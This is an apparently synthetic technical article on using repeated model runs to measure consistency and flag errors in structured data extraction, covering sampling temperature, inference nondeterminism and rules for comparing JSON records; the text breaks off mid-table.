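# Repeated sampling of language models to measure consistency and find errors in structured outputs

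## What repeated extraction is and what it can measure

Companies and researchers use language models to turn invoices, contracts, medical notes and web pages into database entries. The same model can return different entries for the same page on different attempts. Repeated extraction is a way of checking this data: a program sends the model the same request several times and compares the results to see which parts of an entry changed.

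Take an invoice from a paper supplier. A program sends it to a model five times, asking each time for the vendor, the invoice date, the total and the currency, and gets these answers:

| Run | vendor_name | invoice_date | total_amount | currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halden Paper | 2026-04-02 | 4870.00 | EUR |
| 2 | Halden Paper | 2026-04-02 | 4870.00 | EUR |
| 3 | Halden Paper | 2026-04-02 | 4870.00 | EUR |
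| 4 | Halden Paper | 2026-04-02 | 4870.00 | EUR |
| 5 | Halden Paper | 2026-04-02 | 4810.00 | EUR |

Four attempts put the total at 4,870.00 euros. The fifth puts it at 4,810.00.

These answers are structured output, which follows a fixed format with named fields. The format is usually JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs each name with a value. A schema lists the fields an output must have and the type of each value, such as text or a number. The slot total_amount is one field, and a full row of the table is a record, which contains all the fields extracted from one document. A run is one independent call to the model with the same input and no memory of earlier calls.

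A model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The temperature setting controls how random each choice of token is. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks less probable ones. Some models do not let users adjust the temperature. GPT-5 is one of them, according to the University of Maryland course notes *Correct and consistent extraction*.

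### What the runs estimate

For a given input, a model has a whole distribution of possible outputs, some much more probable than others, and each run draws one of them. Write x for the input (the document, the instructions and the schema) and p(v | x) for the probability that a run puts the value v in a particular field. After n runs, the natural estimate of that probability is the share of runs that returned v:

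p̂(v) = (number of runs that return v) / n

For the total of 4,870.00, the estimate is 4/5, or 0.8. More runs bring p̂ closer to p, but p̂ doesn't measure whether the total is correct, because the formula doesn't use the amount printed on the invoice. If the model misreads a smudged digit the same way in 90% of runs, a thousand runs will estimate that rate precisely, but the most common value will still be wrong.

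The table contains two errors. The invoice shows a total of 4,870.00, so run 5 misread a digit. The invoice also gives an issue date of 3 March 2026 and a due date of 2 April, and all five runs entered the due date as the invoice date.

The wrong total is a stochastic error, which appears in some runs but not others. The wrong date is a self-consistent error, which the model gives in every sampled run. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) formally defined self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's answer to a question at temperature 0, then sampled k more answers at a higher temperature. They counted a self-consistent error if the first answer was wrong and all k others had the same meaning as the first. In their experiments, k was 15, the higher temperature was 0.5, and the questions came from trivia and science tests.

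Whether an error is labeled self-consistent or stochastic depends on the number of runs. If a model gives the same wrong value with 95% probability in each run, that value will appear in all five runs of a short test about 77% of the time, but in all fifteen runs of a longer one only about 46% of the time. Some errors labeled self-consistent in the short test would therefore be labeled stochastic in the longer one.

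### Three uses of the same runs

Five runs of one invoice can serve three purposes, and each asks more of the evidence than the last.

Consistency is the easiest property to measure because nobody has to know the correct values. An analyst runs a thousand invoices five times each and counts how often the runs agree on the total. The result applies to the model, prompt and settings used, and it doesn't measure accuracy. In the example, the invoice date gets a perfect consistency score whether or not it is correct.

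To flag doubtful values, the pipeline acts on each disagreement individually. It sends the total to a person and accepts the fields on which the runs agree. This works only if values that vary between runs are wrong more often than values that don't. In the University of Maryland notes, the instructor recommends a version of this method, which is to run the extraction several times and use an answer only if a high percentage of attempts give equivalent results, because models generally tend to give an answer rather than indicate that they don't have one. The instructor also suggests asking the model for a confidence value, or for a blank where it is unsure, but reports little success with that.

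There is commercial demand for flags at this level of detail. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, describe finance and insurance companies whose first trials of model extraction looked promising but who then ran into sporadic errors at scale. These companies want to have staff handle the 1–5% of cases where the model is unreliable and automate the rest. When a record has twenty or more fields, a reviewer also needs to know which ones to check. Their tool is an alternative to repeated extraction that serves the same need by asking a model to check the finished output.

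Choosing a final value is the most demanding use of repeated extraction, because no person checks the invoice and the chosen value has to be correct. Here the pipeline takes a majority vote and stores 4,870.00, which more than half of the runs returned. If the invoice had really read 4,810.00 and only run 5 had been correct, flagging the disagreement would still have sent a reviewer to the right field, but the vote would have stored the wrong amount.

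Flagging and voting both rest on the idea that an uncertain model gives different answers on different samples, so agreement is evidence of correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) sets out this idea before testing it. Agreement is weaker evidence when a model's wrong answers tend to be the same, as they are for the due date here.

### Valid format and correct content

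A record can satisfy its schema and still be wrong. Goh and Mueller give the example of an invoice for $1,530.00 dated February 12, 2024. The output has all four requested fields and software can read it, but it gives the total as 1530.50 and the date as 31 February.

Model providers can now ensure that outputs almost always follow the required format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the usual technique, constrained decoding. The provider's software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. After each token, it identifies which tokens can come next under those rules and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, the model can't write an opening brace partway through a field's name. Training alone had brought one version of GPT-4o to 93% on OpenAI's test of complex schemas, and adding the constraint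 raised it to 100%.

The mask does not affect whether run 5 extracted the correct value from the invoice. Both 4870.00 and 4810.00 are valid numbers, so the grammar allows either. Google's *Structured outputs* guide tells developers to validate values themselves and to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs". Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide promises the right types and all required fields, but the feature does not support numerical limits such as a minimum or maximum. The guide also lists refusals as an exception because they may not follow the schema.

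Enforcing a schema can encourage a model to make up values. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide requires developers to mark every field as required, so the model returns something for each. The guide warns that a model may make up values when the input has nothing to do with the schema. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing a field to hold null, the JSON marker for "no value", which the model can then return for an invoice without a due date.

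Several benchmarks from 2026 show that models can produce validly formatted output with wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best score for correct values was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. *ExtractBench* (2026) tests extraction from PDF files. In one of its subject areas, models produced valid output 90% of the time but passed only 12.5% of the time. Formatting can also fail. In the benchmark's hardest case, a financial reporting schema with 369 fields, none of the frontier models tested produced any valid output.

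*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset of extractions from web pages, shows the errors more directly. Human annotators reviewed 100 records that complied with their schemas by construction, so a check of format alone would have passed all of them. The annotators edited 77 of the records and changed 272 of 858 values, or 31.7%. They also added 23 values and removed 44.

A schema makes repeated runs easier to compare because every run that complies has the same named fields. A program can read the five totals directly, without first finding them in five differently worded paragraphs.

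### Earlier forms of the method

Clinical researchers compared independent copies of the same data long before language models existed. In double data entry, two people separately type a form into a database, and a third person settles any differences. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry*, call it the gold standard for moving paper forms into electronic files, though a laborious one. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008 and found errors in 0.29% of values with single entry and 0.14% with double entry. Few of those studies were controlled comparisons, so part of the difference may come from more careful teams choosing double entry.

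*An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which examines four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, cites earlier evidence that double entry works better than the alternatives, whether two people enter the data once each or one person enters it twice. The one-person version more closely resembles repeated runs of a single model.

The comparison has limits, because typing from a form is mostly copying. A model that reads an invoice or a patient's file also has to decide which date or diagnosis belongs in the field. The nearest human task in the review by Garza and colleagues is medical record abstraction, where a person picks data out of patient records. Its pooled error rate was 6.57%, more than twenty times that of single entry.

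Work of that kind often has no answer key, so researchers have two people code the same material and report how often the two agree. Counting the discrepancies doesn't show who was wrong. As Garza and colleagues write, "agreement measures are not measures of data accuracy". In their own review, one rater did the human equivalent of a repeated run, extracting the figures from the papers and then repeating the extraction on a tenth of the papers at least a year later. They reported reliability of 97% for the number of fields inspected and 85% for the number of errors.

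Voting over a language model's answers originated in work on reasoning tasks. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled 40 outputs for each question and kept the most common final answer. They call this a majority vote, although the most common answer wins even if it appears in fewer than half of the outputs. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with a single output at temperature 0 to 74.4%. On a test of commonsense questions, the model's accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%.

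Their explanation was that correct reasoning can reach the same answer by different routes, while faulty reasoning is less likely to reach the same answer twice. This probably applies less well to extraction. An invoice prints only a few dates and amounts, so several runs that miss the invoice date may all return the due date instead. Voting also has fewer errors to correct in newer models, at least in mathematics. Althoubi found that four reasoning models, already right about 95% of the time on the MATH-500 problems, gained roughly one percentage point when the number of samples went from one to eight.

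Wang and colleagues' method requires that the final answers come from a fixed set or that there be a good test of whether two outputs agree. A currency code easily meets this condition, but a vendor's name may not, since one run can return "Halden Paper" and another "Halden Paper Ltd", and someone has to decide whether those are the same value before counting.

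## Why identical requests return different outputs

The five runs on the paper supplier's invoice used the same document, instructions and schema, yet one returned a different total. The usual cause is sampling, the random choice of tokens. Some variation remains when a developer turns sampling off, because the server's arithmetic can round differently between calls and providers change their models and hardware.

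### Sampling one token at a time

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities and then picks a token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the standard formula, where z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the model has written the first two digits of the total, 48, and only 7 and 1 have a realistic chance of coming next. (This assumes that each digit is a separate token, which depends on the model.) The odds of the right digit against its rival are then:

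p(7) / p(1) = exp((z_7 − z_1) / T)

If the scores of two candidate tokens differ by 1.386, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring token at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, and doubling it takes their square root, which gives 2 to 1.

| Temperature | Chance of the wrong digit in one run | Chance that all five runs return the right digit |
|---|---|---|
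| 0.25 | 0.4% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 74% |
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 13% |

The model's scores are the same in every row, and only the temperature makes the rows differ. A consistency figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports the temperature. At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

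To sample a token, the software generates a number between 0 and 1. If the model gives the token 7 a probability of 0.8 and the token 1 a probability of 0.2, then at temperature 1 a number below 0.8 selects the 7 and any other number selects the 1. An algorithm that only imitates chance produces these numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed produces the same sequence of numbers, so in principle a fixed seed makes even a sampled run repeatable.

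The model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen, so a single random choice can change a whole value. Suppose an invoice has an issue date of 3 March 2026 and a due date of 2 April 2026. Once the model has written "2026-0", the next digit largely determines which date it will copy. If that digit is 3, the day will probably be 03, and if it is 4, the day will probably be 02.

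In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how far outputs drift after such a split. They ran 350 chat requests through a small Llama model, first one at a time and then alongside other traffic, and compared the two outputs for each request. The outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately. Extracted records probably return to matching more readily than chat replies, because the schema fixes the field names and the document supplies most of the values. In the invoice example, run 5 got the total wrong but still returned the right currency.

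### Variation at temperature 0

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) found in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* that identical requests often returned different outputs even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. They ran each of five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. For each task, they counted the questions on which all ten runs chose the same answer, and those on which all ten produced exactly the same text.

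They also calculated two limits on accuracy. The upper limit counts a question as right if any of the ten runs answered it correctly, and the lower limit counts it only if all ten did. These are some of their results for prompts that included a few solved examples:

| Model and task | Same answer in all 10 runs | Same text in all 10 runs | Upper limit on accuracy | Lower limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
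| GPT-4o, following directions | 99.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o, European history | 81.2% | 9.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 50.0% | 0.0% | 88.0% | 44.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college maths | 7.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 3.0% |

The accuracy of whole runs varied less than these limits allow, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Even so, the best and worst of ten runs differed by up to 15%. Longer outputs tended to be less stable.

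GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 50 of the 100 questions in the college maths test. It was right every time on 44 of these and gave the same wrong answer every time on the other six. These six are self-consistent errors, which repetition at temperature 0 would not have exposed.

Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause of the variation because they did not control the companies' servers. Their one clue was that the smallest Llama model gave identical outputs when they ran it on their own hardware, without the techniques that providers use to speed up serving.

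### How other users' traffic changes the arithmetic

In September 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why identical requests return different outputs in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 8 to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

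A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Kernels, the routines that do the calculations on a graphics processor (GPU), divide long sums among the processor's cores. When a small batch would leave some cores idle, a kernel may cut each sum into more pieces to use them. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, which affects the scores of the tokens. The size of the batch depends on other users' traffic, so identical requests can produce different scores.

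Horace He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. The kernels that language models use to generate text generally avoid additions whose order depends on which core finishes first, so the many engineers who had blamed that unpredictable order for the differing outputs were mostly wrong. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs, but a customer controls only one of those requests.

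A request can return different outputs even when it runs alone. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports this on one type of GPU, where the differences stopped once the researchers switched off one of the chip maker's routines. In their logs, one score at the 280th token changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put a different token on top. Those are neighbouring values in the 16-bit format they used. Rounding can alter a greedy choice only when the leading tokens are nearly tied.

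Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model returned 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but a program that compared the two strings would report a disagreement.

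The fix was a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. The hardest part was attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens. A standard kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 in one run and a different number of groups in another. The new kernel always uses groups of a fixed size, such as 256, and puts any remaining tokens in a smaller group at the end. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

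Qi and colleagues provide the closest evidence on structured outputs. They used 188 queries from a function-calling benchmark, in which a model has to name a function and fill in its arguments, much as it would fill in the fields of a record. Changing the other requests in the batch changed the generated call for two queries (about 1%). Sampling can produce far more disagreement, as in the temperature-1 row of the digit example, but a 1% rate could still affect thousands of records in a large archive.

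### Changes of model and hardware

Runs on different days may use different models, even when the request is identical, because some model names are aliases that the provider can point to a new version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records an update to the alias chat-latest on 24 November, announces that the model behind it "will be regularly updated", and recommends the GPT-6.2 models for production use instead. An update is unlikely to occur during five runs sent within a minute, but it could easily occur between last month's runs and today's, so long-running pipelines need to monitor for version changes.

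*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS paper, reports that changing the number or type of GPUs can significantly change responses, even if the model stays the same. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a small rounding difference early on can change the rest of the chain of thought. In an extraction task, the model would do this reasoning before writing the first field.

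Requests that look identical sometimes differ because a program has added the current date, search results or notes from earlier conversations to each prompt. Hydari and Iqbal classify this as a separate source of variation. The remedy is to save the complete input and resend it unchanged.

### What deterministic serving costs

Making outputs repeatable slows the model down, because it must add numbers in the same way for every batch, even when another way would be faster. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that took 26 seconds with standard kernels took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement. The company had not tried hard to optimise the deterministic versions. In the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, would build on this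 work.

Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode. The mode applies to the whole batch, so every request must use the slow kernels even if only one needs a repeatable output. In a separate test, throughput fell by 56% when one of eleven running requests needed a repeatable output.

An alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed and checks them afterwards. It recalculates a fixed number of tokens at a time, so the kernels always add numbers in the same order. If a recalculated token differs from the original, the system discards everything from that point and continues from the corrected token. Only requests that need determinism go through the check. In the test with eleven requests, throughput stayed within 3% of normal.

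The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch invariance into its software. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal but gives no overall figure in its account of the kernels. For attention, DeepSeek wrote two kernels that add in the same order, one for a full workload and one that spreads a single sequence over several processor units when there is spare capacity. It also replaced the standard matrix multiplication library. These changes make bugs easier to find and ensure that the model's calculations match exactly between training and use.

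BlockLock, Qi and colleagues' system, keeps the standard kernels and holds the shape of the data constant instead. In its main mode, it pads each request to a set width and keeps the batch size fixed, so the kernels perform the same additions whatever the other requests contain. This guarantee covers one fixed setup and lapses if the operator changes the type of GPU. In vLLM, another serving program, BlockLock added 5.4–6.9% to processing time, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled it. In a test on one sample of real traffic, however, padding increased processing time by 43.5%.

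Only organisations that run models on their own servers can use these methods, because customers of a hosted service can't choose its kernels. The methods also work with sampling. Gond and colleagues note that SGLang can tie its random numbers to a seed, so the same input and seed always yield the same output. An operator could extract the data from an invoice with five seeds, compare the results, and reproduce all five runs exactly for an auditor a year later.

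### Which settings callers can still change

Developers used to set the temperature to 0 when they wanted stable output, but several recent commercial models, including GPT-5, no longer allow this. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer posted an error message showing that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default value of 1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to many providers' models.

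OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that requests it forwards to that model will succeed but that the temperature setting will have no effect. Because no error alerts the developer, a team could set the temperature to 0, see its results vary and wrongly blame the server's arithmetic.

Setting a seed gives only limited control over whether outputs repeat. Microsoft's reference guide for Azure OpenAI describes the seed as a beta feature, promises only a "best effort" and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". It tells developers to check system_fingerprint, a code included in each response, for signs that the servers have changed. Seed support also depends on which interface a program uses. A 2025 answer in the OpenAI forum thread *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)* explains that the seed works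 with the older Chat Completions interface, while the person asking was using the newer Responses interface.

Losing these settings is less of a problem for repeated extraction than for tasks that need the same output every time, because the runs will still vary and the method uses that variation. However, the analyst can't choose how much randomness to apply.

### Repeatable answers can be wrong

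The most probable token may be wrong. Suppose a smudge on an invoice leads the model to give a wrong digit in the total a probability of 60% and the right one 40%. At temperature 0, all five runs will return the wrong total, barring a change in rounding. At temperature 1, there is about a 91% chance that the five runs will disagree, in which case the pipeline can send the field to a person for review. A fixed seed also hides the problem, because every run repeats the same random draw, whether it was right or wrong.

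Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, observed this in a test of general knowledge. They asked each multiple-choice question ten times at each of three temperatures, and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. These are their results at the lowest and highest temperatures for three of the models:

| Model | Temperature | Consistent answers | Consistent but wrong (share of all questions) | Average accuracy |
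|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 22% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 0.3 | 96% | 15% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 1.0 | 87% | 10% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 98% | 18% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 94% | 16% | 80.5% |

For the small Llama model, the lower temperature improved accuracy by about three percentage points but tripled the share of questions on which it was consistently wrong. A user who judged answers only by whether they agreed would have trusted many more wrong ones. The higher temperature made the model inconsistent on many questions that it usually got right.

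Raising the temperature had much less effect on Llama-3.3-70B, which was still consistently wrong on 16% of questions. Sampling exposes an error only if the model assigns the alternatives a reasonable probability.

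## Deciding whether two structured outputs agree

Every measure of agreement, including statistics such as kappa for categorical values, depends on a rule for when two values count as the same. The rule has to cover cases such as whether a vendor name with "Ltd" matches the same name without it.

Suppose the developer adds line items to the paper supplier's schema and runs the extraction twice more. The first run returns this record:

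```json
{
  "vendor_name": "Halden Paper",
  "invoice_date": "2026-04-02",
  "total_amount": 4870.00,
  "line_items": [
    {"item": "Copy paper", "amount": 3900.00},
    {"item": "Envelopes", "amount": 970.00}
  ]
}
```

The second returns this one:

```json
{
  "invoice_date": "2 April 2026",
  "vendor_name": "Halden Paper",
  "line_items": [
    {"item": "Envelopes", "amount": 970.00},
    {"item": "Copy paper", "amount": 3900.00}
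  ],
  "total_amount": 4810.00
}
```

The two records differ in field order, date format, line-item order and total, but only the difference in total is a real disagreement. Each record contains seven values: the vendor, the date, the total, and a name and an amount for each of the two items.

| Comparison rule | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text of the whole record | 1 of 1 | 0% |
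| Field by field, values as written | 6 of 7 | 14% |
| After normalising the dates | 5 of 7 | 29% |
| After also matching the list items | 1 of 7 | 86% |

Exact text match shows that the records differ but not where. Reading them as JSON removes the difference in field order, because the order of names in a JSON object doesn't matter. Normalisation, which converts values to one standard form before comparing them, removes the date difference, but both runs still give the due date instead of the issue date, so they now agree on a wrong value. The program then pairs each line item with its counterpart, which leaves the total as the only difference.

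### Rules for each type of value

The most detailed comparison rules come from benchmarks, which score outputs against an answer key. The same rules can be used to compare two runs, as long as neither run is treated as the correct one. Two companies, Contextual AI and LlamaIndex, released unrelated benchmarks in 2026 that are both called *ExtractBench*. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, which includes the 369-field schema that every model failed on, specifies a comparison rule for each field in the schema itself. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* applies the same strict rule to nearly every field.

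Dates are fairly easy to normalise. LlamaIndex's scoring code recognises eight common formats and rewrites them as year, month and day, so "March 28, 2019" and "3/28/2019" both become 2019-03-28. It leaves some strings unchanged because they may not be dates, including strings of only digits and any that would give a year outside 1900–2100. Conversion can't resolve whether 03/04/2026 means 3 April or 4 March, so it is safer to specify one date format in the schema's instructions.

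Currencies need a lookup table that maps "€", "euro" and "EUR" to one code. The dollar sign is ambiguous because several countries use it, and a program that always reads it as US dollars could hide a real disagreement.

One output may contain the text "1,000" where another contains the number 1000. LlamaIndex's rule counts these as different. A schema that requires a number avoids the problem, since the model can't then return text.

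The second is how large a difference to ignore. LlamaIndex allows none, while Contextual AI's preset for amounts allows 0.1%. On an invoice for 4,870 euros, that is 4.87 euros, so a total misread as 4,810 still counts as a mismatch. On an invoice for 104,870 euros, it is about 105 euros, so the same misread digit (104,810) passes as a match. A tolerance makes sense for values that the model has calculated or that are rounded in the document. An exact comparison is better for amounts copied from a page.

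Tolerances also complicate voting. With a 0.1% tolerance, 100.00 matches 100.08 and 100.08 matches 100.16, but 100.00 doesn't match 100.16. A program therefore needs another rule to group the three values, such as rounding them all first.

Names vary the most. LlamaIndex's code collapses extra spaces and then requires an exact match, including capital letters. For particular fields on scanned forms, it allows listed exceptions, such as ignoring capitals or comparing only the last ten digits of a phone number. LlamaIndex set these exceptions before scoring any system. Analysts comparing runs should do the same, because an analyst who loosens the rules after seeing the disagreements can raise the agreement rate at will.

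Contextual AI gives names to a language model, which judges whether they mean the same thing. A developer can add instructions, for example that "Inc" and "Incorporated" are equivalent. This handles variations that nobody listed in advance, but the model may give different answers on different calls. A company with a register of suppliers can instead look up each extracted name and compare the supplier numbers.

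### Empty and missing values

If an invoice has no due date, one run might return null, another might return an empty string, a third might leave out the field, and a fourth might write "N/A". All four probably mean that the model found no date, but a simple program would count them as four different answers.

LlamaIndex's benchmark scores a missing field the same as null. Contextual AI's benchmark distinguishes them in order to separate omission, where the model leaves out a value that the document contains, from hallucination, where it supplies a value that the document lacks.

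A program that compares repeated runs can usually treat the different ways of reporting "nothing found", such as null and a missing field, as the same answer, provided it also records how often each occurs. A field that is missing from only some runs may indicate a formatting fault or an output that ended early. If one run gives a value and another gives null, the program should always count this as a disagreement, since one of the two must be wrong.

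Agreement on empty fields can also make a model look more stable than it is. Suppose two runs fill in a form with 100 fields. Both leave the same 90 blank, and they disagree on five of the other ten. The overall agreement rate is 95%, but it is 50% on the ten fields that at least one run filled in.

### Matching list items

Comparing lists by position can overstate disagreement when a run skips an item. If one run omits the first of 50 line items, every later item moves up one place, and the program may report 50 disagreements instead of one missing item.

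LlamaIndex's code instead counts the fields on which each possible pair of items differs, then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the fewest differences in total. The usual method for this is the Hungarian algorithm. Suppose the difference scores are 0.1 for A1 and B1, 0.2 for A1 and B2, 0.2 for A2 and B1, and 0.9 for A2 and B2. A program that took the pair with the lowest score first would join A1 to B1, leaving A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm would join A1 to B2 and A2 to B1, for a total of 0.4.

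The program has to match whole items. If it compared the names as one list and the amounts as another, it would miss a run that swapped the prices of the envelopes and the copy paper. It may also need a limit on how different two matched items can be, or it will pair unrelated items that are left over. *Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) reports that Stickler, a tool from Amazon Web Services, has such a limit.

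The order of a list sometimes matters, as in a ranking or the steps of a procedure. Drchal's software lets users specify in the schema whether it matters for each list. The software also handles records that refer to each other by number. Two runs could describe the same staff correctly but number the people differently, so that "mentor: 1" in one run and "mentor: 91" in the other both mean Alice. The software first ignores the numbers and pairs people by details such as name and role, then uses those pairs to translate the references. If two engineers are both called Dave, it tells them apart by their mentors.

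### Rules that are too strict or too loose

An overly strict rule counts equivalent answers as disagreements. Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2025), in *Noise or Nuance*, measured the effect of this in a task where a small Qwen model had to complete facts, such as which countries border a given country. They kept an answer only if it appeared at least twice. The F1 score, which combines precision (the share of returned answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers returned), was 0.147 when a program counted identical strings. It rose to 0.205 when a language model grouped the answers and could treat "NYC" and "New York City" as one. The researchers suspected that the model also added new answers while grouping, which may explain part of the gain.

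An overly loose rule hides real errors. One common way to allow for typos is Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character edits that turn one string into another. Contextual AI's fuzzy rule accepts two strings if their similarity on this measure is at least 0.8. If totals were stored as text, the rule would accept "4870.00" and "4810.00", though at least one must be wrong, because they differ in one character of seven (a similarity of 0.86). It would reject "Halden Paper" and "Halden Paper Ltd", though the suffix is harmless, because they differ by four characters of sixteen (a similarity of 0.75).

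Embeddings are better at recognising different wordings of the same thing. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. Programs usually compare two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The method works poorly for figures. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. If the question was who owned over 15% of a company, for example, a sentence about a 20% stake should have scored closer to it than the same sentence about a 5% stake. The correct answer scored closer 54% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing, and the models did no better than guessing on four-digit integers.

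That task is harder than telling two amounts apart, because the model also has to represent "over 15%". Opitz and Michail (2026) compared measurements directly in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*. In two widely used models, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", probably because "2.5" and "7.5" look more alike. The best of 24 models ranked pairs of distances correctly about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A pipeline can use embeddings to compare descriptions, but it should compare amounts, dates and reference numbers by exact rules.

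### Tree edit distance

Field-by-field rules require both records to have the same layout. When layouts differ, a program can compare the records as trees. The record is the root, each field is a branch, and the values are the leaves. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and renames that turns one tree into the other. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) counts every change equally and then scales the result so that identical trees score 1. If a model puts an address directly under the root when it belongs under a user, the distance rises even though the address is correct.

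The basic measure gives every edit the same weight, so renaming the leaf 4870.00 to 4810.00 counts as much as renaming 2026-04-02 to "2 April 2026". The order of branches is also a problem. Drchal explains that an algorithm by Zhang and Shasha computes the distance efficiently when order matters, but that no efficient exact method is known for unordered trees. A restricted version is practical because it reduces comparing each node's branches to a pairing problem that the Hungarian algorithm can solve.

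### How STED compares two records

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined this approach with embeddings in *STED and Consistency Scoring*. They designed their measure, Semantic Tree Edit Distance (STED), for repeated outputs from one model. It works in four steps.

First, the program converts each JSON record into a tree. Objects become nodes with a labelled branch for each field, lists become nodes that hold their items, and single values become leaves.

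Second, it calculates the cost of changing one node into another:

cost = w_s × (structural difference) + w_c × (content difference)

The weights w_s and w_c set how much each part counts. The program splits field names into words, so that "userName" becomes "user name", and compares names and text values by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It compares numbers exactly.

Third, the Hungarian algorithm pairs the children of each node with those of its counterpart in the way that minimizes the total difference. The program repeats this at every level of the tree, so swapping two fields or two line items does not add to the difference.

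Fourth, it turns the cost at each level into a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − min(1, (d + 0.1 × u) / m)

Here d is the cost of the matched children, u is the difference in the number of children, and m is the larger of the two child counts. If two records match perfectly on nine fields and one of them has a tenth, then d is 0, u is 1 and m is 10, so the missing field barely lowers the similarity, to 0.99.

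The documentation for Amazon Science's *STED and Consistency Scoring* code compares two example records about John, aged 30. One has "city: New York" and the other has "location: NYC". Their similarity is 0.865, whereas a strict comparison would find a missing field and an extra one.

Drchal points out that STED ignores order in every list and has no settings for individual fields. A developer can't set it to compare vendor names loosely and invoice dates strictly. Dates and invoice numbers are usually text in JSON, so STED compares them by embedding and may rate two different dates as nearly the same.

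### Tests of STED on altered records

Wang and colleagues started with 75 usable JSON samples and altered them in controlled ways to make 2,400 test cases. They reworded values without changing the meaning, changed the meaning, renamed fields, or rearranged the structure. They compared STED with ordinary tree edit distance, with BERTScore (which compares texts through the embeddings of their tokens) and with DeepDiff, a rule-based comparison library. These are the average similarities to the original records:

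| Alteration | STED | Tree edit distance | BERTScore | DeepDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
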